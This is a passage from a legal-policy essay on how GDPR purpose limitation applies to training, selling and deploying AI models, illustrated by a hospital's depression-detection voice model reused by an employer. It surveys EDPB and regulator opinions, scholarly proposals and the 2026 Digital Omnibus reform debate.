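Some lawyers and regulators think the status of the hospital's parameters matters less than it seems, because the employer cannot use the model without supplying an applicant's voice. The GDPR regulates the "processing" of personal data, not models or machine learning as such. Processing covers almost anything one can do with personal data, including collecting, storing, combining, using and deleting it. Training a model on patients' recordings is processing, and so are running the model on an applicant's recording and producing a score for that applicant. On this view, each operation needs its own justification, and the employer cannot rely on the hospital's.

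### Separate operations

*AI Meets the GDPR* (2025), a chapter published by Cambridge University Press, explains that legislators deliberately left the GDPR's provisions open-ended so that they would apply to any technology. For machine learning, the chapter recommends dividing a project into smaller groups of operations that share a purpose, and then identifying who is responsible for each group.

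In the chapter's example, a company trains a model and offers it to a bank, which uses it to predict whether customers will default on loans. The company is the controller for the training data. The bank is the sole controller for its customers' data because it decides why to process them and which details to put into the model, even if the company still has some influence over how the algorithm works. If the company calculates the predictions on its own computers on the bank's behalf, it is a processor, meaning a firm that handles data on a controller's instructions. According to the chapter, one must assess the data, the purpose and the lawful basis together, because a basis that justifies one combination of data and purpose may not justify another.

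Regulators divide up the work in much the same way. The *Public consultation* (2024) of the CNIL, the French data protection authority, describes developing and deploying a system as separate processing, which may involve different organisations and different people's data. The ICO, its British counterpart, applies a law on purpose limitation that comes from the GDPR. Its *Generative AI second call for evidence* treats developing a generative model and developing an application based on it as different purposes, since the same language model can answer customers' emails or draft contracts. The ICO also wants the people whose data go into the finished application to understand why their data are used.

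According to the National Law Review, the CNIL accepts that a model's development and deployment in principle pursue one purpose if the developer has a single, precisely identified use in mind from the start. A hospital that builds a screening tool for its own clinicians might therefore have one purpose throughout, but this reasoning does not cover an employer that acquires the tool years later.

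This approach is practical because an authority investigating the employer can ask which recordings went into the model, what came out and what the employer did with the result. It doesn't have to examine the model itself or decide whether its parameters still contain a patient's data. But the approach leaves some uncertainty. Paal points out in *Artificial Intelligence as a Challenge for Data Protection Law* that the GDPR hardly addresses AI, so lawyers have to rely on general provisions with vague wording and unclear exemptions.

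### What Biega and Finck defend

Asia Biega and the legal scholar Michèle Finck defended purpose limitation in detail in *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* (2021). They were answering critics who thought the principle obsolete because big data depends on repeatedly reusing information. They also defended data minimisation, the rule that a controller may use only the personal data it needs for its purpose.

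Biega and Finck base part of their argument on computer science. Researchers have found that in search, translation and image recognition, adding more data brings smaller and smaller improvements. In simulations, search and recommendation systems could still personalise their results fairly well after researchers had randomly shuffled the queries or ratings in users' profiles. Biega and Finck conclude that many systems could work with much less personal data than they use, so machine learning's need for data is not a good reason to abandon purpose limitation or data minimisation.

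They accept that purpose limitation is not strict in every respect. They think the duty to specify a purpose is largely a matter of skilled drafting. A video service whose stated purpose is too vague would very likely satisfy the rule by writing "provide personalized video recommendations", without changing its practices. The duty still makes controllers think about what data they need before collecting it. Only the requirement that a purpose be legitimate has much substance at this stage, because it brings in other law, such as employment and non-discrimination law.

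Biega and Finck regard the ban on incompatible use as a much stronger limit, because it binds a controller once the purpose is fixed. They also distinguish training from use under the GDPR's exception for statistics. Training a model on many people's data might count as statistics, because the result is an aggregate, but applying the model to one person's data does not. So even on a wider reading than the CNIL's, the exception does not cover the employer.

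Some recommendation models train on every user's ratings and then make recommendations to those same users without needing new data. Because the people who contributed data to the model are also the people it assesses, they can invoke the purpose for which their data was originally collected against both the training and the recommendations.

As for the obstacles, Biega and Finck class several as technical:

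- Nobody has an agreed way to measure whether data serve a purpose. A company can measure "improvement" by clicks, search time or user interviews, and these may point in different directions.
- A person who withdraws consent can stop further use of their data, including, on their reading, data encoded in a model. But this often means retraining the model, which is expensive.
- They knew of no method for checking from the outside whether a system uses data only to improve the service as promised. A company could also build a system that seems to need all its data when a smaller set would do.

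Minimisation also raises a legal difficulty, because it can conflict with fairness. Using less data may make a system worse for some groups than for others, and a company that deletes information about gender will find it harder to check for discrimination.

Biega and Finck blame the rest on weak enforcement. Authorities lack money and technical staff, and their workloads are uneven because a company's European seat determines which authority is responsible for it. Compliance is costly and rules out some profitable analysis, while a penalty is unlikely, so a company may rationally choose not to comply. They see the same weakness in consent, and doubt that online consent often meets the legal standard. They cite British research from 2019 in which 63% of people accepted that advertising funds online services, but only 36% did so once they learned that personalised advertising uses personal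 data beyond browsing history.

Authorities have sometimes acted. In 2020, for example, the Spanish authority fined a bank that had kept processing a customer's data for sixteen years after the business relationship ended. That case depended on dates, which an inspector can read from a file. Checking what a model does with data is harder, and more funding alone would not supply the missing audit methods. But these objections are mostly about how authorities apply the law, and they do not undermine the main claim that the rules already cover the use of a model.

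### When the training was unlawful

In September 2024 the Irish data protection authority asked the EDPB whether unlawful training also makes later use of a model unlawful. The EDPB answered in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), adopted that December.

In its statement of scope, the EDPB says that the opinion does not analyse the compatibility of purposes under Article 6(4), or the rules on special-category data and automated decisions. It adds only that Article 6(4) may be relevant and that national authorities should assess whether it applies. The opinion uses "unlawful" training to mean training that breaches the principle of lawfulness in Articles 5(1)(a) and 6, above all training without a lawful basis. It therefore covers a hospital that had no lawful basis for training. It does not settle what follows if the hospital had a basis but trained the model for an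 incompatible purpose, or had no justification under Article 9 for using health data. A lawyer could argue only by analogy that the consequences should be the same.

The EDPB considers three scenarios. In the first, the model retains personal data and the organisation that trained the model, here the hospital, also uses it. If an authority orders the hospital to delete the patients' data, the hospital cannot keep processing them in the model. Without such an order, the authority must judge case by case whether training and use have separate purposes, and how far the lack of a legal basis for training affects the use. If the hospital relies on its legitimate interests to use the model, the unlawful training weighs against that justification, for instance because patients might not expect the later use.

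In the second scenario the model retains personal data but someone else uses it, as when the employer obtains it from the hospital. The employer is responsible for ensuring that its own processing is lawful, and the EDPB wants authorities to consider whether it appropriately checked how the model was developed. The employer should ask where the data came from, whether the data leaked in a breach, and whether an authority or court has found an infringement. The check should be more thorough if using the model poses greater risks to the patients. The EU's AI Act requires the supplier of a high-risk system to declare that the system complies with data protection law. The EDPB allows authorities to take this declaration into account but does not treat it as conclusive.

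In the third scenario, which is the most important for the hiring tool, the hospital trains the model unlawfully but makes it anonymous before anyone uses it. The EDPB sets a demanding test for anonymity. The likelihood of obtaining training data about individuals from the model must be insignificant, and a developer's claim that the model is anonymous is not enough. If the model passes, the GDPR does not apply to its operation, and the unlawful training should not affect that operation. The GDPR does apply to an applicant's recording when the employer feeds it into the model, but the lawfulness of that step does not depend on how the hospital trained the model.

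In each scenario the authority can still act against the original training. It can fine the hospital, temporarily restrict the processing, or order it to erase some or all of the dataset. It can also order the hospital to erase the model if that is proportionate. It may consider how serious the infringement was, what erasure would cost, and whether retraining would remedy the infringement. National law may be stricter. The EDPB mentions an Italian provision that bars anyone from using data processed in breach of data protection rules.

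### The employer and the applicant

Suppose the employer recorded an interview so that its managers could compare candidates' answers, and now runs the depression model on the recording. The employer processes the applicant's data when it measures the applicant's pauses and pitch, when it produces the score of 0.70, and when it rejects the applicant because of that score. It is the controller, as the bank was, because it decided to run the model and chose the recording.

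Testing for depression is a new purpose, so the employer must apply the compatibility test. The data subject this time is the applicant, not a patient, so the test takes losing the job into account. The other factors also weigh against the employer. The applicant was in a weak position and expected the managers to listen to the answers, not a model to look for signs of illness in the voice. Replacing names with codes or restricting access would not help much, because the aim is to make a decision about the applicant. The new use would almost certainly be incompatible.

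The employer could try to avoid the test by giving advance notice that it will assess "psychological resilience", but the stated purpose must also be legitimate. Since 2 February 2025 the AI Act has prohibited the use of AI to infer people's emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons. According to *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* (Marassi, 2025), the European Commission's guidelines apply the ban to employers that use such systems and to every stage from recruitment to dismissal. The law firm Lewis Silkin reports in *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025) that the draft guidelines expressly deny the medical exception to systems meant to detect burnout or depression at work. The guidelines are not binding, and an employer might argue that depression is an illness and not an emotion. If the Commission is right,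 though, rewording the notice will not make the purpose legitimate.

This part of the applicant's protection depends on a ban elsewhere in the law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains that the ban covers emotion recognition only in workplaces and education. It would not stop a lender from running the same model on recorded telephone calls.

The employer also needs a lawful basis. Consent is doubtful. *AI Meets the GDPR* questions it for employees because of the imbalance between them and their employer, and applicants face the same imbalance. The employer also could not easily show that the test was necessary for a contract, since it can hire people without testing them. That leaves legitimate interests, for which the EDPB requires that the interest be lawful, clearly stated and real, that the processing be necessary for it, and that the person's own interests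 not outweigh it. An employer has a real interest in finding people who can do the work, but it could set them a work sample or check their references instead. A secret or unavoidable health test would probably fail on both necessity and balance.

Under the position that the Council of the EU agreed on 21 October 2026, the GDPR would state explicitly that controllers may rely on legitimate interests both to develop and to operate AI systems. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) notes that many providers already rely on legitimate interests for training, although the legality of this is disputed, and that the European Parliament will probably not settle its own position until February 2027. Even if the change becomes law, a lawful basis alone will not make a new use compatible with the purpose for which the data were collected.

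Finally, the employer needs a condition under Article 9 if the score counts as health data, as the Court of Justice's broad reading of inferred information suggests it does. Explicit consent has the same problem of unequal power. Another condition covers duties and rights under employment law, but a law or collective agreement would have to authorise the test. A third allows health professionals bound by secrecy to assess an employee's capacity for work. A company doctor might be able to rely on this third condition for a proper examination, but a recruitment manager using software could not.

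In this step, the applicant has the right to ask what data the employer holds, obtain a copy of the score, challenge its accuracy, object to the processing and demand erasure if the processing was unlawful. The GDPR's separate rule on automated decisions may also apply. None of these rights depends on whether the hospital treated its patients properly. But the applicant has to suspect that there was a score to use them, and a rejection letter may not mention one.

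### What is left for the patients

The patients are in a weaker position. If the model is anonymous, the employer processes none of their data, so they cannot invoke purpose limitation against the employer, object to the processing or have data erased. In its reply to the consultation, the CNIL says that reusing a model that has stored no personal data "does not pose any difficulties", even outside research. A patient who gave a recording to help people with depression may therefore have helped build a tool that keeps people with depression out of work.

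Defenders of existing law can answer that the patients were protected earlier, when the hospital collected the recordings and had to state a specific purpose. The ICO thinks developers should consider at that stage the kinds of deployment a model could lead to. If the hospital was already planning a hiring tool, it had to tell the patients, who could have refused. If it concealed the plan, the authority can act against the training and perhaps have the model erased.

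This answer works against a dishonest hospital, but not against one that trained the model for genuine research, with valid consent, and only later decided to sell it. The training was lawful at the time, so there may be no infringement for an authority to correct. Withdrawing consent will not help either, because Biega and Finck's argument for withdrawal applies only to data that remain encoded in the model.

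The defenders can say that the patients have no claim that data protection law ought to recognise. The law protects people against what others do with information about them, and an anonymous model reveals nothing about any patient. Participants in an ordinary medical study likewise cannot forbid an employer to read its published conclusions. The hiring tool threatens the applicant, and the law already gives the applicant grounds to stop it. This position is coherent, but it treats a patient's interest in what the recordings help to build as ending once the data can no longer identify the patient. Van den Hoven's patients cared about more than being identified; they were content for doctors to use their medical data to cure a stranger.

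## The view that purpose limits must be extended to the model itself

Rainer Mühlhoff, a philosopher at the University of Osnabrück, and Hannah Ruschemeier, a professor of public law at the University of Hagen, want the law to protect that wider interest. They propose a purpose limit on the trained model itself, which would apply even if the model held no personal data. Their paper *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, a preprint in January 2024 and a journal article in 2025, opens with the example of a clinical research group whose model predicts psychiatric diagnoses from patients' speech. An insurer then obtains the model and runs it on calls to its telephone hotline. Something similar may already be on the market. According to *AI models*, a heise online interview with them, one company offers personnel departments software for recognising depressed applicants by their voices.

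### How the original purpose gets lost

In *KI-Regulierung durch Zweckbindung für Modelle*, Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier (2024) divide the life of a model into training, handling and application. Handling is whatever people do with the finished parameters, such as storing them, selling them or building them into a larger system. The GDPR covers training and application, but it doesn't cover handling if the parameters are anonymous, as Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier think they are in many important models. A developer can work towards anonymity with differential privacy, which adds random noise during training so that no single record noticeably changes the result. Lawyers disagree about when a model is anonymous, but the danger to applicants is the same whether or not it is.

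The original purpose can also be lost before training, if the hospital anonymises its research dataset and passes it to an insurer to train its own model. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier cite press reports from 2023 that UK Biobank, a research database of volunteers' health data, had shared anonymised datasets with insurance companies.

They argue that a sale weakens the original purpose even when the data are still personal, because the buyer is a new controller and can rely on a new lawful basis. This view is more pessimistic than the CNIL's guidance, which requires the supplier to check compatibility before passing the data on. Their argument is more convincing for anonymous data and models, because no such check applies to them.

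Defenders of existing law answer that the employer must still justify what it does with each applicant's voice. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier reply with a case in which nobody could easily tell that a medical model was involved. A model estimates people's risk of hepatitis B from their social media use. A software company builds its parameters into a larger system that decides whom to invite to interview and outputs only "yes" or "no". The system never displays or stores an estimate of hepatitis risk, so an applicant who asks for a copy of their data will not find one and would struggle to prove that the medical model had influenced the decision.

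### Predictive privacy and informational power

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier want controls on a model before anyone uses it, partly because of an idea Mühlhoff developed in *Predictive privacy* (2023). Mühlhoff distinguishes three threats to privacy. An intruder may steal confidential data. Someone may re-identify people in anonymised data, as the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney did when she found the medical records of the governor of Massachusetts in a dataset the state had released for research. The third threat is prediction, which requires neither theft nor re-identification.

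Suppose a small share of Facebook's users state their sexual orientation on their profiles. Facebook has more than two billion users, so this gives the company several million examples that link orientation to the pages people "like". A model trained on those examples can estimate the orientation of everyone else, including people who chose not to disclose it. Mühlhoff defines a violation of predictive privacy as predicting personal information about someone without their knowledge or against their will, in a way that could lead to unequal treatment.

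Each patient who consents to join the depression study helps make depression detectable in strangers who were not asked. Removing the patients' names does not protect those strangers, because training needs only the link between speech and diagnosis. Mühlhoff concludes that individuals should not be entirely free to decide which data they disclose to large data companies, since they are partly deciding for others.

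Mühlhoff also thinks that an accurate prediction can violate predictive privacy. Statistics may show that smokers as a group get cancer more often, but treating Alice as a future cancer patient because she smokes is a bet on a single case. He calls this step from the group to the individual the "prediction gap". This part of the argument is open to dispute, because doctors make such bets whenever they offer screening to people at higher risk, and few patients would want them to stop. Mühlhoff acknowledges that bank advisers and recruiters made predictions about people long before machine learning. The scale has changed, since the owner of a model can apply it to millions of people at almost no extra cost. Scale seems a better reason for special rules than the prediction gap, which is just as wide when a recruiter relies on a hunch.

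Mühlhoff therefore also defines predictive privacy collectively, as the protection of the community against the predictive capacities of large data processors. Whoever holds the depression model can learn something about anyone whose voice they can record. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier call this ability informational power and argue that the holder has it before testing any applicant. In their view, a model's mere existence poses a greater risk when the public has less control over its possible uses.

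Proponents of this view base it on the law of risk prevention, especially environmental law, which lets authorities restrict a dangerous activity before it has harmed anyone. The restriction must be proportionate, so a greater possible effect on people justifies a stricter rule. This reasoning fits a platform with data on millions of users better than it fits a hospital with one small model. The hospital gains little power by keeping the model in its clinic, but if it sold the model to an insurer, the insurer could gain much more.

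### What the proposal would require

The proposal lets people train, use or transfer a model only for the purposes for which its training data were collected. Its rule for datasets requires anyone who trains a model to be able to prove why the data were originally collected, and to keep the model within those purposes. This rule applies from the moment someone uses the data for training, and does not forbid the transfer of anonymous data.

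Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier propose that developers state a model's purpose in advance and document it throughout the model's life. They leave open whether the law should require the declaration at training or when the model goes on the market. Requiring it at training suits their argument better, since a developer can copy or sell a model long before it becomes a product.

They also leave open whether the model's purpose must be identical to that of the training data or merely compatible with it. They consider the factors in Article 6(4) far too vague to borrow, and prefer lists of permitted and prohibited purposes like those for the European Health Data Space, an EU scheme that opens health records to research and other secondary uses. The Commission's draft permitted public health surveillance, official statistics and teaching, among other purposes, and prohibited using the data to exclude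 people from insurance. In heise online's interview, Ruschemeier adds that the scheme prohibits advertising and use in credit contracts.

Research would keep its privileges under the GDPR, but models and anonymised datasets produced under those privileges could be used only for research. A strict reading would stop a clinic from using the depression model to treat anyone, although the patients presumably hoped it would be used for treatment. To allow that use, the hospital would have to name diagnosis and treatment as purposes when it recruits patients.

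Anyone who used, modified or republished a copy of the model would have to keep to the model's purpose. Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new examples, is a modification, so the limit would still apply. For example, an employer that fine-tuned the depression model on its own interviews could still use it only for the model's medical purpose. The rule for datasets would also cover the new examples, so a fine-tuned model could presumably be used only for purposes that both the original and the new data allow.

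Under Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's proposal, everyone who trains or reuses a model would have to check the purpose of its training data and assess how others might misuse the model. If the assessment identified a possible high-risk use, such as hiring, the developer would have to register the model in a public database and would need the supervisory authority's permission before publishing it. The authority could instead require hosted access, in which users send inputs to the developer's computers and receive results but never hold the model's parameters. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier suggest the European Commission's AI Office as a possible supervisor. The details were still unsettled in June 2025, when they said in a talk at Oxford that they would develop criteria for registering, monitoring and restricting purposes.

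Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier also want a democratically legitimate body to decide which purposes are desirable. This is separate from their demand that a model's purpose match that of its data. If a company pays volunteers to record their voices, tells them that it is building a tool to detect depression in job applicants, and then builds that tool, the purposes match and only the public body could object.

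### The effect on the depression model

Suppose the patients gave their recordings for research to improve the diagnosis and treatment of depression, the hospital trained the model lawfully, and the model is anonymous.

| Act | Under the GDPR | Under the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital sells the model to an employer | The sale is outside the GDPR | The hospital breaks the rule by selling it |
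| The employer runs it on interviews | The employer must justify using the applicants' data and would probably fail | The employer also breaks the model's purpose limit, even if applicants agree |
| A software company builds it into a larger hiring system | Building the system is outside the GDPR if it involves no other personal data | The company breaks the rule before anyone uses the system |
| An insurer trains its own risk model on the hospital's anonymised dataset | The training is outside the GDPR | The insurer breaks the rule by training |
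| Another hospital uses the model to help diagnose its patients | The second hospital must justify using its patients' data | The use fits the model's purpose |

The main change is that an authority could act against the hospital or the software company before any applicant had an interview. It would have to prove only that the parameters had gone to someone with the wrong purpose, not that the model had affected a particular hiring decision. The patients would get no new right to sue or to withdraw the model, so they would have to rely on the authority to enforce the purpose they had agreed to.

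### Objections and replies

The proposal assumes that a model has a purpose, which is doubtful for many current systems. *The value chain of general-purpose AI* (Küspert, Moës and Dunlop, 2023) describes general-purpose models as building blocks for hundreds of single-purpose systems. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) observes that policymakers designed many of their tools around assumptions about task-specific AI. The law firm Cripps, in its *Foreword and summary*, considers purpose limitation extremely important but argues that the conventional version cannot work for generative AI, because nobody can predict what users will enter.

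Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier intend their rules to cover general-purpose models too, and expect developers to register the largest ones. But developers train such models partly on text from the open web, whose authors wrote for many reasons, mostly without AI in mind. A literal reading of the rule for datasets would forbid much of this training. In the interview, Ruschemeier comes close to accepting that result, saying that big technology companies should train only on data whose origin they know and can prove. A milder solution would be to allow the training but prohibit certain uses of the models. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's interest in lists of purposes suggests this approach, but the limit would then no longer come from the purpose of the training data. The proposal works much better for a predictive model built from one identifiable dataset.

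One might also object that the rules would block useful research. If the hospital's model turned out to help detect Parkinson's disease, a purpose of "diagnosing depression" would rule out that use, although many of the patients would probably welcome it. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier reply that purpose limits help research in the long run, because people may stop volunteering their data if they cannot trust institutions to keep their promises. This is plausible, but they do not estimate how many people would do so, so it is hard to weigh against the research that the rules would prevent.

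Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's better answer is that purposes can be fairly broad. Their example is "medical care", which would cover both Parkinson's and depression but exclude hiring. A purpose that broad is close to one of Walzer's spheres, but it might be too vague by the Article 29 Working Party's standard. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier also mention that a model's purposes could be extended later, but leave the criteria to separate work. If a public body could approve a Parkinson's study within weeks, the objection would be much weaker.

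Published models are hard to control. Once a developer has put a model's parameters (often called its weights) on the internet, anyone can copy them, and no authority can recall every copy. The authors acknowledge this, which is why they want the authority to decide before publication. For models already in circulation, the rule would work mainly through the threat of penalties, which might deter a large insurer but probably not an anonymous developer abroad. Ruschemeier argues that models are at least easier to regulate than datasets, because they need a certain infrastructure and can't suddenly appear all over the world. This is true of training the largest models, but a small depression model runs on an ordinary laptop.

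Ruschemeier's larger concession is that one cannot infer harm from anonymised data in general. In a liberal society, the state must justify each restriction by pointing to a risk, and she even says there is "no constitutional basis" for regulating such data. This weakens the rule for datasets more than the rule for models. The rule's defenders could reply that it does not restrict anonymous data until someone trains a model on them, and that the resulting model poses a more definite risk than a table of figures.

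The EU's AI Act already uses the term "intended purpose", so one could ask why a second purpose rule is necessary. The Act defines it as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider", who is usually the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. The provider states this use in its instructions, advertising and technical documentation. The intended purpose largely determines which duties apply. For example, systems intended for selecting job applicants count as high-risk.

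Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier object that providers define the purpose themselves and may describe it in a way that avoids the high-risk category. They also argue that the Act regulates high-risk uses but does not treat the sale of a model for a new use as a risk in itself. They wrote the preprint before the Act's text was final, and the final version addresses some of their concerns. Anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties, so an employer could not avoid those duties by citing the hospital's description of the model as a medical tool. The exemption for open-source systems, which they feared would let dangerous applications escape regulation, does not cover high-risk systems or prohibited practices.

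The final AI Act still does not require a system's purpose to be compatible with the purpose for which its training data were collected. Providers of high-risk systems must have procedures that cover the original purpose for which any personal data were collected. But if a company recorded that its training data came from psychiatric patients who had volunteered for medical research, the Act would not for that reason stop it from selling the system to a life insurer.

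## The view that purpose limits should be relaxed for AI

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier want a hospital to decide early what its model is for, and every later owner to be held to that purpose. Other scholars think data protection law already demands such decisions too early. They argue that nobody can foresee every use of a large dataset when it is collected, so tying the data to the first stated purpose can block valuable work without protecting anyone. They developed most of this argument in 2016 and 2017, when lawyers talked more about "big data" than about AI. Since November 2025, the EU's institutions have been working on amendments to the GDPR that would turn a small part of the argument into law.

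The argument for relaxing purpose limits rests on two claims. The first, about value, is that analysts often discover what data are useful for only after the data have been collected. The second, about harm, is that a use is better judged by the interests it affects than by how far it departs from the purpose stated in an old privacy notice. One can accept either claim without the other, and they support different reforms.

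### Value discovered after collection

The legal scholar Tal Zarsky argued in *Incompatible* (2017) that purpose limitation leaves companies that look for patterns in large datasets with poor options. Researchers in a conventional study start with a question and collect the data they need to answer it, but analysts of large datasets often start with the data and get their questions from the patterns they find. A company working this way can try to predict analyses that nobody has thought of yet, or it can go back to its customers every time and check each analysis against what it first told them. Zarsky expected companies either to ignore the rule or to obey it and do worse analysis. Obeying it would slow innovation in Europe, perhaps without giving Europeans any more privacy.

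Suppose that five years after the depression study, a neurologist notices that early signs of Parkinson's disease can be heard in the same recordings. The hospital could not have mentioned this on the consent form. Some patients have since died or moved away, and those who answer a new request for consent may differ from those who don't, which could distort the results. The GDPR's presumption in favour of research may already help the neurologist. It is much less likely to help a company that recorded its customers' voice commands, notices the same pattern and wants to sell a screening service.

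In *Regime Change?* (2016), Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Yann Padova agreed that much of the value of data comes from reuse, but they were more hopeful about the GDPR. They thought its allowance for statistical purposes could let companies search existing data for new patterns. Regulation would then focus less on collection and more on what organisations do with the results. The CNIL's narrow reading of "statistical" has since made it very difficult for AI developers to rely on this allowance.

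The claim about value is often true, but the compatibility test exists for purposes that nobody foresaw, so the claim doesn't justify dropping it. It supports a test that a controller can pass with reasonable effort when it only wants to look for patterns. Germany's Constitutional Court took a similar position on statistics in its census judgment. Biega and Finck's evidence that extra data bring diminishing improvements also suggests that the losses from a purpose limit may be modest in some systems, although it has little bearing on rare discoveries like the neurologist's.

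A larger difficulty is that harmful uses are also discovered after the data has been collected. An employer who realises that a medical model can screen job applicants has found new value in old data, just as the neurologist has. Permitting the Parkinson's study but forbidding the hiring tool therefore requires a further reason, which the claim about harm is meant to provide.

### Interests in place of purposes

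In *Privacy for the Homo Digitalis* (2016), the Dutch legal scholars Lokke Moerel and Corien Prins proposed that legislators abandon purpose limitation as a separate test. Controllers would instead have to pass a single test of legitimate interest at every stage, from collecting the data to using, reusing and destroying them. They would have to show what interest the processing serves and why that interest outweighs those of the people concerned.

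A single interest test would make the law looser in some places and stricter in others. The Parkinson's study's weak link to the treatment of depression would no longer count against it. But a controller could no longer protect itself by announcing a wide purpose in advance. For example, if the shop that collects addresses to deliver sofas tells customers at the till that it will also sell the addresses to a credit-rating firm, and they tick a box, purpose limitation places few further limits on the sale. Under a single interest test, the shop would still have to justify how the ratings affect its customers.

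The Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank, takes a similar approach to AI. Its *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026) argues that developers and the people whose data they use have largely the same interests in some work, such as reducing bias or covering more languages, and that the law should distinguish such cases from those in which their interests conflict. A purpose rule does this badly, because a harmful use can be closer to the original purpose than a harmless one.

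A test of interests still has to consider purposes. The GDPR already contains such a test in Article 6(1)(f), and the final version of the EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026), adopted on 10 November, requires controllers to articulate their interest clearly. A company that collects data in the hope of finding a use later cannot meet this requirement, and nobody can decide what processing is necessary for an unknown purpose. The guidelines also include people's reasonable expectations in the balance, which depend largely on what people were told when they gave their data.

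The controller carries out the balancing and has an interest in allowing the processing. It must document its reasoning before it starts, but the people concerned usually don't see that document. A stated purpose is a cruder test, but a patient or regulator can compare it with what the hospital did without first agreeing on how much weight medical progress deserves.

It also matters whose interests are weighed. Read literally, Article 6(1)(f) has the same gap as the compatibility test, since it leaves out the job applicant's interests when the hospital trains its model. Moerel and Prins's approach could cover the applicant when the employer runs the model. To cover the sale of an anonymous model, legislators would have to widen the balancing test to include the interests of people who are not in the data.

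Some objections to reuse do not concern interests in this sense. Van den Hoven's library reader would benefit from being recommended a low-fat cookbook but would still resent a librarian who had seen their cholesterol level. Balancing the interests can count that resentment as a harm, but a large enough benefit would then outweigh it. Someone who thinks medical information has no place in a library, or in hiring, will not accept that result.

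### What the Commission proposed

The reformers of 2026 mostly ask for much less than Moerel and Prins did. In *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (Truth on the Market, 2026), the legal scholar Mikołaj Barczentewicz supports confirming that AI developers can rely on legitimate interests and tolerating sensitive data that end up in training sets by accident. He also criticizes an enforcement culture that resists any meaningful limit on what counts as personal data, and doubts that new wording alone would change it.

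Both changes come from the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws that the European Commission proposed on 19 November 2025. According to Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development*, its Article 88c, on the lawful basis for AI, would have recognised developing and operating AI as a potential legitimate interest, provided the processing was necessary and passed a balancing test. Controllers would have had to minimise the data, be open about the processing and give people an unconditional right to object.

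A new Article 9(2)(k) would have added an exception to the ban on processing special-category data, for data that remained in a training set despite developers' efforts to keep it out.

The Commission also proposed amending the purpose limitation rule in Article 5(1)(b). Reuse for research, statistics or archiving in the public interest would count as compatible regardless of the conditions in Article 6(4), provided the controller applied the safeguards that Article 89 requires. Finally, the Commission proposed a definition of scientific research, which would determine who benefits from this rule.

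These changes affect different duties:

| Proposed change | Duty it concerns | Effect on the compatibility test |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate interest for AI (Article 88c) | Lawful basis | None by itself |
| Leftover sensitive data (Article 9(2)(k)) | Ban on processing special-category data | None by itself |
| Research, statistics and archiving (Article 5(1)(b)) | Purpose limitation | Rules out the test for these purposes |
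| Definition of scientific research | Scope of the research rules | Determines how many projects avoid the test |

The political fight has mostly been about Article 88c, although it concerns only the lawful basis. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (July 2026) treat lawful basis and purpose limitation as separate requirements. A company that collects web pages to train a model must comply with purpose limitation and also meet the three conditions for legitimate interest.

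Suppose a social network has stored its users' posts for fifteen years to show them to the users' friends. Article 88c would help the network argue that it has a lawful basis for training a language model on the posts. But training would be a new purpose, so the network would also have to pass the compatibility test, which it could fail even with a lawful basis.

The separation may be less clear in practice. A developer could argue that legislators would not have written a special article for AI if they expected the compatibility test to defeat it in ordinary cases. Once the GDPR mentions AI training by name, companies will also say that users should expect it. These arguments would not change the text of Article 6(4), but they could influence how an authority applies it.

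Article 88c would change very little for the hospital. Its recordings are health data it collected on purpose, so the exception for leftover data would not cover them. The hospital would still need another justification under Article 9, and would still have to apply the compatibility test to recordings it made for treatment. The research amendment would matter much more, because a genuine study that met the safeguards would not have to pass that test.

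Funta and Kohlenz already regard the research presumption as binding, and the Commission's wording would largely settle the dispute over its strength in their favour. The dispute would then move to the definition of research, which in the Commission's version includes research that also pursues a commercial interest. If developing a better voice product counts as research, a company could reuse its customers' recordings without considering whether they would have expected it. If the definition requires real scientific methods and openness, the amendment would mostly help universities and hospitals.

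A definition of research in the GDPR could also affect other areas of law. Wyber (2026), in *What Counts as Scientific Research?*, points out that no EU law currently defines research in its operative provisions, although copyright law repeatedly relies on the concept. If legislators copied the GDPR's definition into other laws, they would copy any mistake in it too.

### From Article 88c to Article 88bis

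The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, adopted a joint opinion on the proposal on 11 February 2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that they opposed the Commission's plan to narrow the definition of personal data. Barczentewicz adds that they wanted to delete Article 41a, which would have given a body other than the EDPB the authority to interpret part of the law. The EDPB had already accepted in its 2024 opinion on AI models that developers can rely on legitimate interests if they meet the conditions, so Article 88c would mostly have confirmed an option developers already had.

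The Council, which represents the member states, at first moved away from the Commission's position. Its *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) is dated 20 February. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil-society groups, welcomed an early compromise because it appeared to drop the new definitions of personal data and scientific research. In April, the member states also explicitly rejected Article 88c, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*.

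By June the Council's draft mentioned legitimate interest for AI again, but only in a recital. The law firm Noerr complained in *Digital Omnibus AI is nearing the finish line* that deleting the article sent the wrong signal, because current practice pushes companies towards asking for consent, which barely works for training. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft of 22 June, followed five earlier compromise texts and would have amended fourteen articles of the GDPR. Ambassadors did not adopt it. According to AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), eight member states asked for more time, and the item came off the agenda.

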